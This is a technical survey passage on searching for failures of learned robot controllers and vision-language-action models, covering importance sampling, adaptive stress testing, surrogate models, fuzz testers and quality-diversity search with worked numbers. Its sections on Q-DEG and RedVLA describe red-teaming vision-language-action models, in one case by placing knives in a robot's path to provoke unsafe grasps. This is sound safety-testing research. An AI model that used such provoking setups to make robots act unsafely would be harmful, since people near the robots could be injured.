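C is 1 if the rollout failed and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over random environments. The square root gives the estimate the smallest possible variance if the predictor f is exact. Because real predictors are not exact, Uesato and colleagues made the exponent adjustable, rather than fixing it at 1/2.

Suppose the humanoid falls in a quarter of rollouts from 1% of starting poses, and in one of every 10,000 rollouts from the rest. The true failure rate is 0.26%. With an exact predictor, the tester runs half of the hard poses it draws and 1% of the easy ones, so Z is 0.0149 and hard poses make up 34% of the sample. About 84 of 1,000 rollouts then end in a fall, compared with 2.6 in random tests. Each fall from a hard pose counts for 0.0149/0.5, or about 0.03, so together these falls contribute 0.25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.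 Rare falls from easy poses contribute the remaining 0.01.

With the same formula, a bad predictor can make the estimate unreliable. If f is one in a million for a pose that often causes falls, the tester runs that pose once in every 1,000 times it comes up, and a single fall from it counts for about 15. The estimate is still right on average as long as f never reaches zero, but it will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

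The method needed 750 rollouts to estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 rollouts and random testing needed 510,000.

Uesato and colleagues then used both methods to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at different points in training. With random tests, the median choice was a version that fell once in 30,000 rollouts. With the predictor, it was one that fell once in 100,000. The last version saved fell once in 50,000. Because reliability did not rise steadily during training, if a controller trained with one reward function fails half as often as a controller trained with another, the reason may be when training stopped.

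### Searching for the most likely failure

Uesato and colleagues chose each environment before the rollout began, but some failures depend on what happens during the rollout, such as a pedestrian changing direction as a car approaches. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences by treating the search as a separate reinforcement-learning problem. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a search algorithm called the solver chooses a disturbance, such as the pedestrian's next movement, at each time step. The simulator applies it, the system under test reacts, and the simulator returns how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.

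The goal, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) puts it in general terms, is the most probable trajectory that ends in a failure. With a for disturbances, s for states and E for the set of failures, this can be written as

maximise p(a₁|s₁) × p(a₂|s₂) × … × p(a_T|s_T), subject to the final state being in E

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying probabilities, so the solver receives a reward of log p(a|s) at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard reward, which also subtracts the miss distance when a run ends without a failure, so runs that come closer to failure are penalized less. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) gives a version with a constant penalty and an optional term for near misses.

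Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who either lurches once, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or stumbles five times, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The lurch scores −6.9 and the stumbles score −11.5 in total, so the solver should settle on the lurch. Normal steps barely lower the score, so the penalty for a run without a failure has to exceed 6.9. Otherwise, the solver will score higher by not causing a collision.

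*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The search found several categories of near mid-air collisions, and the results contributed to the system's certification. ACAS X is not a learned robot controller, so these results are evidence only about the search. A second version searched for failures relative to a baseline, the older system TCAS. Zhou and colleagues later suggested a similar comparison of two controllers for RoCUS.

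For road vehicles, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a solver based on deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than one based on tree search, and did so more efficiently. Both solvers give a designer a plausible sequence of events leading to a failure, but not a failure rate. The sequence is only as plausible as the probabilities the designer assigned to the disturbances.

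### Surrogate models for learned controllers

More recent work on learned controllers mostly uses the training log. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) introduced Indago, which trains a classifier on the log and then changes an environment step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues only picked from randomly drawn environments. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) added variety as a second goal of Indago's search. This raised the median number of distinct failures found over 50 runs from 5 to 7 on a parking task and from 3 to 5.5 on a self-driving task.

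*DreamTest* replaces the classifier with a world model, a network that predicts how a rollout will unfold step by step. The world model learns from the log to predict the next observation, the controller's next action, whether the rollout ends and whether it has failed. To score a new environment c, it imagines K rollouts and combines its predictions:

s(c) = (1/K) × Σ over rollouts Σ over steps (probability of ending at this step × predicted failure at this step)

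The simulator then runs only the environments that the search finally proposes, to check whether the controller really fails in them.

*DreamTest* tested three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One parks a car among other vehicles, one keeps a humanoid upright for 300 steps, and one, DonkeyCar, steers around a track using camera images. Each method could check 50 environments in the simulator. The table shows the average number of new failures among those 50 over ten runs. For each surrogate, it shows the best combination of ten trained models and a search algorithm.

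| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random tests | 0.5 | at most 4 | below 1 |

The world model's lead over the other surrogates is statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid. Imagining the rollout mattered most for DonkeyCar, where removing it reduced the accuracy of the ranking from 0.393 to 0.177. On this measure, a random ranking has a score equal to the failure rate. For the humanoid, accuracy fell only from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

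All surrogates found far more failures than random tests, but the DonkeyCar margin is hard to interpret. When *DreamTest* reran roads from the training log, the finished controller failed on 12.8% of them. Fifty random draws from the same distribution should contain about six failures, but the random tests found fewer than one, probably because they used easier roads.

The comparison also counts simulator runs but not computing time. At the parking controller's failure rate of 1.4%, random testing needs about 1,000 rollouts to find 14.5 failures. Training ten world models takes about 200 minutes, and the search takes another 30 to 60. If everything runs in sequence, random testing is faster whenever a parking rollout takes less than about 14 seconds. A surrogate is more worthwhile when testers can reuse it for many searches.

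### Outdated labels and replayed failures

*DreamTest* identifies two errors in how earlier studies measured success. The first is that they evaluated surrogates by treating the labels in the training log as the truth, even though an environment where the controller failed halfway through training may be easy for the finished controller. *DreamTest* reran the logged environments with the finished controller and compared the results.

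When the parking simulations were rerun, 71 recorded failures passed and 20 recorded passes failed. These changes affected only 2% of the 4,547 labels, but because failures are rare, about 60% of the recorded failures no longer failed. For DonkeyCar, the share was about 38%. Rerunning changed the scores but not which surrogate came first. For parking, for example, the world model's ranking accuracy fell from 0.156 to 0.120, but the new score was about twice that of the next best surrogate.

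A single rerun cannot show whether a result changed because the controller learned or by chance. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. Such similar numbers suggest that many of these poses can lead to either a pass or a failure, so testers would have to run each one several times to know how often the finished controller falls.

The second error affects searches that start from recorded failures. If the search returns a starting point unchanged, or changes it and then changes it back, an ordinary count includes it as a new failure. In one DonkeyCar test, a genetic algorithm guided by the world model proposed 50 roads, and the car drove off an average of 36.8 of them. Of these, 33.0 were exact copies of roads in the log, so 3.8 were new failures. Ranking 3,000 fresh roads and running the top 50 found 12.2 new failures.

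*DreamTest* counts a failure as new only if its environment differs from those of all recorded failures after each number is rounded to four decimal places. This removes copies, but a road with one bend shifted slightly still counts as new, so *DreamTest* also groups the failures by how the rollout unfolded, such as how the car drifted off the road. The genetic algorithm's new failures fell into an average of 1.1 groups, compared with 4.8 for the ranking.

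Removing these errors does not solve a deeper problem with learning from past failures. In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that such predictors concentrate on known patterns and miss new ones. Their method alternates between making small changes to promising environments and jumping to regions it has not tested. They report that, averaged over five decision-making systems, it generates critical environments, mostly ones where the task fails, at a rate 56% higher than competing methods.

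*DreamTest* gives the argument some support. About 44% of the roads on which the finished DonkeyCar controller failed were labeled as passes in the log, so a search that starts from recorded failures begins far from many of the real ones. The world model was also less accurate on parking slots missing from its training data. It scored a failing environment above a passing one 82% of the time on familiar slots and 63% of the time on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

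### Failure-based testing

A tester can also use common sense about what is difficult instead of a predictor. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, begin with the environments they expect to be hardest. For a cart that balances a pole, these are the starting states with the greatest speed and tilt. They spread their tests evenly over the possible environments by placing each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones.

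Lin and colleagues chose well-trained controllers that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged across 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-based testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random tests | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
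| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity search | 1,616 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Generative model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Failure-based testing needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing. The four other guided methods beat random testing in only 4 of 16 comparisons. Three of them, all but the generative model, look mainly for environments where the controller earns a low reward, which does not always help find failures. In Cart Pole, every successful rollout earns the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish a near failure from an easy success. In Lunar Lander, some harmless environments earn low rewards and draw the search away from real failures.

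Reward guidance worked best on Mountain Car because low-reward environments surround the failures. But MDPFuzz's figure of 96 rollouts excludes the 2,000 successful rollouts that the method needed to start. Counting those, it used about 2,100 rollouts, roughly as many as random testing.

Failure-based testing has its own advantage, a person's hint about where to look. Lin and colleagues did not compare it with random tests confined to the same difficult region, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the even spacing and how much from the hint. The hint can also be slightly wrong. In Mountain Car, the failures lay to one side of the predicted spot, which helps explain why the method needed 444 tests there.

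### Fuzz testing on a fixed time budget

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzz testers. Fuzz testing began as a way to find bugs in ordinary software by running it on huge numbers of altered inputs. For a controller, a fuzz tester typically keeps a pool of environments, alters one of them, runs the controller and uses the result to decide what to alter next. The original MDPFuzz also favoured environments that led the controller through unfamiliar states, a feature called coverage guidance.

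*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the original experiments and added three new tasks and a random baseline. Its results contradicted the original claims for coverage guidance, and it recommends against using it. It also found that the published code did not include the version without coverage guidance. Coverage guidance is also slow. Lin and colleagues found that it took about 553 seconds to analyse one humanoid environment, so they switched it off.

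*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzz testers, including an updated MDPFuzz, with random tests. Each method had 12 hours per task and five repetitions. In random tests, the controllers failed 1.1% of the time at driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), 1.6% at walking on two legs over rough ground (BipedalWalker) and 7.2% at driving through city traffic in the CARLA simulator. To exclude impossible environments, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable controller succeeded in the same environment.

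| Failures found in 12 hours | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz (quality diversity) | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model (generative) | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Of the five fuzz testers, only MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. On MountainCar it found 2% more, a difference about as large as the variation between repetitions. It chose better environments there, since 1.31% of its tests exposed a failure, compared with 0.91% of random tests. But choosing them took time, so MDPFuzz ran 446,000 tests while random testing ran 627,000. On the first two tasks, random testing found more failures than the other four fuzz testers because it spent all its time on rollouts.

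In CARLA, each rollout is so slow that the time spent choosing tests hardly matters, and all methods ran about 2,000 tests. QDFuzz and G-Model overtook random testing, and MDPFuzz found almost twice as many failures. However, the results of MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied widely across the five repetitions, with standard deviations of more than half the average, so the size of their lead is very uncertain.

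Many failures may come from only a few faults. Kang and colleagues count two failures as distinct if the starting environment or the trajectory differs at all. When they grouped the CARLA failures by trajectory, the 291 from MDPFuzz fell into 2 groups, while the 157 from random tests fell into about 6. A designer would probably learn more from the random tests.

This also explains why MDPFuzz leads in this evaluation but does badly in two others. Once a fuzz tester has found a failure, it can produce many more by slightly altering the same environment, which raises its total over 12 hours. Lin and colleagues stopped at the first failure. *DreamTest* allowed only 50 simulator runs, which gives a fuzz tester little chance to build on what it finds, and MDPFuzz found fewer than one new parking failure on average.

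Together, these experiments support using guided search when rollouts are slow and the tester has useful information to guide it, such as a training log or a sound idea of what is difficult. They do not show that guided search can replace random tests in general.

### The need for a failure criterion

Every method in these experiments needs a test oracle, the software-testing term for a rule for deciding whether an outcome is correct. The humanoid must not fall, and the DonkeyCar must stay on the road. A humanoid that flails its arms to keep its balance still passes, and so does a car that weaves from one edge of the road to the other.

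The choice of rule raises a further problem for someone debugging a reward function. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the reward already included a large penalty for hitting a wall or falling, so the search found environments where the controller failed at what it was rewarded for doing. In such cases the reward function may be sound, and the natural remedy is more training, perhaps on the failures themselves. When the reward is faulty, the controller earns a high score while behaving badly, so fuzz testers that look for low rewards are unlikely to find the problem.

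A designer can write a rule that does not come from the reward, such as a minimum distance between the simulated arm's elbow and the divider. Like the behaviour functions in RoCUS, such a rule helps find only the problems the designer has already thought of.

Metamorphic testing makes rules easier to write when nobody can say exactly what the right behaviour is. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gimitest* that the tester states how behaviour should change when the environment changes. For example, if gravity doubles, a landing spacecraft should use more thrust. Similarly, mirroring the obstacles across the diagonal from start to target should mirror the path. Testing that rule might have exposed the leftward bias that Zhou and colleagues noticed in their plots.

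Such rules can cover behaviour the designer has never seen, but somebody still has to think of the relation. Gross and colleagues add that a controller can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. For example, a controller that shudders equally in an environment and its mirror image would pass the test.

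## Simulation experiments that collect many different revealing environments

MDPFuzz found 291 failures in CARLA, but they fell into only two groups, so a designer could learn little from most of them. Quality diversity search is meant to avoid this repetition. The user chooses characteristics that should vary across environments, such as the distance between two objects, and the search looks for the most revealing environment for each combination of their values. It stores these environments in an archive, a grid with one cell per combination.

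### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known algorithm of this type, MAP-Elites. Their examples come mostly from engineering design, such as finding the fastest robot of every height and weight. To test a controller, one keeps the controller fixed and searches over environments instead:

1. Choose a score and a few characteristics, and divide the range of each characteristic into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
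2. Run the controller in some random environments and place each environment in the cell that matches its characteristics. If several land in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
3. Pick a stored environment at random and alter it slightly.
4. Run the controller in the altered environment and compute its score and characteristics.
5. Store the altered environment if its cell is empty or if it beats the cell's occupant, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

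Suppose the designer of the simulated arm wants to see jerky movements at every distance from the divider. The score is average jerk, and the characteristics are the target's sideways position and the arm's average clearance. One stored environment has a clearance of 12 cm. Moving its target by 2 cm lowers the clearance to 8 cm and makes the movement slightly smoother. A search that only maximized jerk would discard the new environment. MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell is empty, and a further change to it may produce a very jerky movement right beside the divider.

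Because the score can be any behaviour function, MAP-Elites does not need a rule for what counts as a failure. The archive also shows where the controller behaves well, which helps a designer see where a problem begins. Empty cells are harder to interpret because, as Mouret and Clune point out, either no environment produces that combination or the search has failed to find one. Unlike RoCUS, MAP-Elites does not account for how likely each environment is, so the share of cells that contain failures is not a failure rate.

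In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) applied quality diversity search to learned controllers. They sorted environments into the cells of an archive by how the controller behaves rather than by how the environment is laid out, so failures in different cells should reflect different bad decisions. They searched for environments where the controller earns the lowest total reward, then picked out the failures from the finished archive. On three tasks, they report finding more diverse faults than a method built specifically for testing controllers, with the same number of tests.

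Lin and colleagues found in Lunar Lander that a low reward can be misleading. Mazouni and colleagues also discuss novelty search, which has no score and only looks for behaviour unlike what it has already stored. It may suit a designer who suspects the reward function is faulty, because the reward cannot steer the search away from the fault.

### Shared control of a robot arm

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used MAP-Elites to test software that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. The person wants the arm to grasp one of two or three bottles. The software estimates which one from the joystick movements and helps the arm reach it. They tested two published algorithms, neither of which is a learned policy, and focused mainly on one called hindsight optimisation.

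In this study, an environment consists of the bottles' positions in an area of 25 by 20 cm and the behaviour of a simulated user, given by five sideways errors of up to 5 cm in the user's path. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the wanted bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. The first characteristic is the distance between the wanted bottle and the nearest other one. The second is either the combined size of the user's errors or the user's "rationality", an estimate of how directly the joystick commands point at the wanted bottle.

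Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random tests and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, which they used to search only for the longest times. They ran each method five times per setting, with 10,000 environments each time. The table gives the average share of cells filled, followed by the sum of the times in those cells, called the QD-score.

| Characteristics | Random tests | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
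|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3%, 3,464 s | 24.8%, 4,540 s | 62.8%, 10,128 s |
| Distance and errors, two bottles | 48.4%, 7,782 s | 38.9%, 7,422 s | 63.0%, 11,216 s |
| Distance and errors, three bottles | 41.9%, 7,586 s | 34.5%, 7,265 s | 57.4%, 11,204 s |

MAP-Elites leads on both measures, mainly because it fills more cells. Dividing the sums by the number of filled cells gives an average of 6.4 to 7.8 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.2 to 7.2 for random tests and 7.3 to 8.4 for CMA-ES. Neither measure counts failures, so two cells in which the arm succeeds after 5 seconds add as much to the QD-score as one in which it runs out of time.

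Random tests fill few cells because sampling environments evenly does not sample their characteristics evenly. The combined size of the user's errors is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is small only if all five errors are small. If each error is equally likely to take any value in its range, only about 1 in 12,000 simulated users falls in the lowest tenth of the scale. On average, 10,000 random environments would contain less than one such nearly perfect user.

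The most surprising failure involved such users. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly towards the back one, the arm stopped at the front one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the cost function that the software minimises. The cost of a bottle is constant while the arm is far away and falls as the arm gets close. The arm passes near the front bottle on its way to the back one, so the front bottle's cost drops and the software assigns a probability close to 1 to that bottle being the user's goal. The software's command towards the front bottle then cancels out the user's weaker command to move on. When they removed the part of the cost that falls near a bottle, the arm reached the back bottle. The user could also have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way.

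This example comes close to debugging a reward function, because a search found a failure and people traced it to a term in a numerical objective. Nikolaidis (2024) reports in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* that the failures in the archive led to a revised cost function. But the software uses its cost function directly, so a change takes effect at once, whereas a learned controller has to be retrained after its reward changes and may develop new faults in the process. The researchers who built the test also found and repaired the fault themselves.

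The failure depends on the bottles being in line, which none of the characteristics measured. Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed the alignment when they replayed environments from the archive. They suggest measuring it as a characteristic in the next search. A designer can therefore start with rough characteristics and refine them, as long as someone watches the rollouts.

MAP-Elites may not have been necessary to find this failure. Mouret and Clune say that the algorithm is unnecessary when a tester can step through the characteristics directly. Here, a tester can calculate the distance between bottles and the size of the errors from the environment's settings, without a rollout. The tester could choose a value for each and fill in the other details at random. With 2,500 cells, a budget of 10,000 rollouts allows four per cell, including the cells with nearly perfect users. Fontaine and Nikolaidis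 compared MAP-Elites only with random tests that spread the settings evenly, not with this shortcut. The shortcut does not work for rationality, which also depends on where the arm moves, and MAP-Elites had its largest lead over random tests on rationality.

The second algorithm, linear policy blending, takes a weighted average of the user's and the software's commands. In a test with an obstacle, the archive contained collisions even for nearly perfect users. These happened when the user steered round one side of the obstacle and the software round the other, a failure that earlier theoretical work had predicted. Hindsight optimisation avoided such collisions.

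Nikolaidis describes later versions of the search that add a surrogate model. The search fills an archive using the surrogate's predictions, the simulator checks a sample of them, and the results are used to train a better surrogate. In a task where a person labels packages while a robot stamps them, this search found a simulated person who moved too quickly for the robot to infer the person's goal, so both went to the same package. Another layout pushed the arm to its joint limits. In the joystick task, the archive showed that the arm never ran out of time if the objects were more than a certain distance apart, however erratic the user was. A designer can act on this by spacing the objects further apart.

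### Q-DEG and vision-language-action models

Zhao, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to much larger learned controllers in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (October 2026). Their method, Q-DEG, searches for environments in which a vision-language-action model often fails, then trains the model further on its own successes there. They tested π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate. In the normal layouts, the models succeeded in 96% to 98% of rollouts.

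An environment consists of 25 numbers. Six set the camera's position and angle, three set the light's position, three set the colour of the table background and three set the colour of reflections. The other ten are the coordinates of objects on the table. A random change can make the instruction false, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate. Q-DEG then repairs the layout by finding the smallest change that satisfies the task's constraints, and subtracts the size of that change from the environment's score.

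The model then runs four times in the environment, and the share of runs that fail is the estimated failure rate. Q-DEG places the environment in the archive using the model's internal activations at the start of each run. These are the 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, that the last layer before the action output produces. Q-DEG averages them over the four runs and reduces them to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The two numbers retain about half of the variation and give the environment's position in a 100 by 100 grid.

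Q-DEG generates new environments with CMA-ES, the optimiser that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used as a baseline. CMA-ES draws eight environments at a time from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well. When no environment in a batch improves on its cell, Q-DEG picks a filled cell at random and restarts CMA-ES from the environment in that cell with the highest failure rate.

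### The threshold rule

If Q-DEG scored an environment by how much it improved on the best in its cell, most scores would be ties. Four rollouts allow only a few failure rates, so after one environment with a rate of 0.75, the next one like it would score zero, and CMA-ES would have no direction to follow. Q-DEG instead gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at zero and rises slowly. With f for the estimated failure rate and α for the learning rate, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.1, the rule for a layout that needs no repair is

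score = f − t

new t = (1 − α) × t + α × (the larger of f and t)

Suppose several environments, each with a failure rate of 0.75, land one after another in a cell that starts empty. The first scores 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The second scores 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, and the threshold rises to 0.9 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.1425. The fifth scores 0.49, less than the 0.5 that an environment with a failure rate of 0.5 would score in an empty cell. The search therefore explores a productive region for a while before environments elsewhere score higher.

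Nikolaidis explains that if α is 0, the threshold never moves and the search only looks for failures, while if α is 1, the threshold jumps to the latest improvement and the search leaves the cell at once. A slow-moving threshold matters most when many environments have the same score, for example because their rollouts all run out of time, since it pushes the search towards cells it has visited less often.

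In Q-DEG's tests, each method had 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 environments, so at least 92% of the archive's 10,000 cells stayed empty. A threshold affects the search only when several environments share a cell. With so few environments, cell size probably influences the results, and a coarser grid would push the search to spread out sooner.

### Environments found and robustness after fine-tuning

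Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two baselines. Randomisation draws environments from a fixed, narrow distribution around the normal layout. Failure-only search uses CMA-ES to raise the failure rate and keeps no archive. The researchers counted the environments in which the model both failed and succeeded at least once in four rollouts.

All three methods found hundreds of revealing environments. Failure-only search found about as many as Q-DEG on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but Q-DEG found more on π0.5, which rarely failed. Q-DEG's environments also looked more varied for all three models. Zhao and colleagues measured this by passing the first camera image from each environment through DINOv2, a network trained on images, and averaging the distances between the outputs.

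They then fine-tuned each model on the shortest successful rollout from each of these environments, plus a tenth of its original training data. They held out a fifth of each method's environments for testing. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and test environments | Before fine-tuning | After randomisation | After failure-only search | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST: normal layouts | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
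| π0-FAST: from randomisation | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
| π0-FAST: from failure-only search | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| π0-FAST: from Q-DEG | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: normal layouts | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: from randomisation | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: from failure-only search | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: from Q-DEG | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
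| π0.5: normal layouts | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| π0.5: from randomisation | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| π0.5: from failure-only search | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| π0.5: from Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Fine-tuning with Q-DEG improved all three models on all the difficult environments, by up to 44 percentage points, but lowered their performance on the normal layouts by 2 to 7 points. It gave the best result in six of the nine comparisons on difficult environments. The evidence is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT, whose average over all four test sets rose from 61.4% to 79.2%, compared with 70.1% for the better baseline. For π0-FAST, the gains on two of the three difficult sets were below 2 points. For π0.5, the average was 80.9% with Q-DEG and 79.1% with failure-only search. Q-DEG also supplied more environments for training π0.5, so its small lead may come from the amount of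 data as well as the variety.

Random testing could probably do better than this baseline. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing the 25 numbers evenly from their full ranges, which made most environments too hard. The full ranges produced no usable environments for π0-FAST and 29 for OpenVLA-OFT, but 179 for π0.5. After fine-tuning on those 179, π0.5 averaged 75.7% over the four test sets, 7 points more than with the narrow randomisation. On the environments from failure-only search, it succeeded in 60.2% of rollouts, slightly more than with Q-DEG. A random distribution of intermediate width might give better results than either the narrow or the full ranges, and would be a more demanding baseline.

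These models learned by imitating demonstrations, and fine-tuning trains them to imitate successful rollouts. Zhao and colleagues also ran trials on a real arm, but because no reward function is involved, the study cannot show whether the environments would help someone revise one.

### Environments that always fail

Q-DEG sets the failure rate to zero if all four rollouts fail. The environment stays in the archive, but the search gets no credit for it and it supplies no training data. This makes sense for fine-tuning, which needs a successful rollout to copy, and it steers the search away from impossible tasks. But the rule also applies to many environments where success is possible but rare. If the true failure rate is 90% and the rollouts are independent, all four fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

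The rule also changes what the search looks for. An environment with true failure rate p scores p − p⁴ on average in an empty cell, again assuming no repair.

| True failure rate | Chance that all four rollouts fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 63% | 16% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 96% | 0.03 |

Q-DEG's score peaks at a failure rate of about 63%, and an environment where the model fails 90% of the time scores about the same on average as one where it fails 25% of the time. Reliable failures may matter most to a designer. If a model always reaches for the wrong bowl when the table is blue, the fault is easy to reproduce and study, but Q-DEG gives that environment the same score as one where the model never fails.

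A designer would want these environments listed separately, and would want a check that the task is possible in them, such as the second controller that Kang and colleagues used. More rollouts would also help. A controller that truly fails 90% of the time in an environment has only a 12% chance of failing all of 20 rollouts, although testing each environment then takes five times as much simulation.

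### RedVLA's search for unsafe behaviour

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) changes much less of the environment than Q-DEG does. It only adds one hazardous object, such as a knife, to a normal scene. The object starts near a place where the gripper usually travels or grasps. If nothing unsafe happens, the method moves the object towards the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times. It stops when the model does something unsafe, such as grasping the knife, and does not try to collect different failures.

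Six vision-language-action models showed the targeted unsafe behaviour in an average of 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes, depending on the model. OpenVLA, the weakest model in normal scenes, had the lowest share, probably because a model has to carry out part of the task before it meets the hazard. RedVLA measures safety separately from success, and the two often differ. In one group of tests, π0.5 completed 85.1% of the tasks and behaved unsafely in 96.3% of episodes, so it must have done both in at least 81%. Q-DEG would record those episodes as successes, and a reward that covers only the task would also miss the unsafe behaviour. RedVLA's separate measure is therefore closer to what a reward designer needs, although the designer still has to name the hazard in advance.

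### Who decides what counts as different

Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose characteristics that a person can understand, so a designer can look at their archive and see that the arm fails when bottles are close together. But someone has to guess which characteristics matter, and can't include them all because each one multiplies the number of cells. Three characteristics with 25 intervals each give 15,625 cells, and a fourth gives 390,625.

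Q-DEG avoids the guess by using activations, but its axes have no names, so a designer who sees a cluster of failures in the grid has to open the environments to find out what they share. The activations also come from the start of the rollout, before the robot has done anything. Two environments may therefore land in distant cells because one table is red and the other blue, even if the model misses the bowl in the same way in both. Environments that look alike may share a cell even if the model drops the bowl in one and grasps the plate in the other. The picture distances that Zhao and colleagues use to confirm the variety also compare only how the scenes look at the start, so they have the same limitation.

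Characteristics based on the rollout are closer to what a designer wants to know. Mazouni and colleagues take one such approach, and Nikolaidis suggests another, which is to record the highest probability that the robot's software assigns to a wrong goal. This separates failures where the robot misjudged the person's goal from those where it judged correctly and still failed, which need different fixes. A reward designer could similarly separate failed rollouts with a low reward from those with a high reward, because a high reward for a failed rollout points to a fault in the reward function.

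A tester can also learn the characteristics from people. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) uses people's answers to queries to train a model that describes behaviour, and MAP-Elites uses this description for its archive. On a standard set of test problems, the learned description matched human requirements much better than descriptions learned from data alone, and the resulting solutions were more diverse by human preference. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) found that the search did better when the learned measure was better at predicting people's judgments, so a tester can check these predictions in advance to see whether there is enough feedback. To save labour, some of its experiments replaced human judges with DreamSim, a model of human preferences. For a robot, the judges would need to watch rollouts rather than compare still pictures, because two scenes that look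 identical at the start can end in clearly different failures.

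## Trials on physical robots and vehicles

The searches described so far ran in simulators, and a designer who acts on their results assumes that a real robot would behave the same way. This assumption contains three claims: that an environment produces the same behaviour on hardware as in simulation, that the hardest conditions in simulation are also the hardest on hardware, and that a repair made in simulation improves the real robot. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a simulator can, for example, rank lighting conditions correctly by difficulty even if every success rate it produces is wrong.

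### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simulated failures of a self-driving car on a test track. The car ran Apollo 3.5, which combines neural networks for detecting obstacles with other software, so the results are not about a single learned controller. In every test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. Three numbers defined each environment: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

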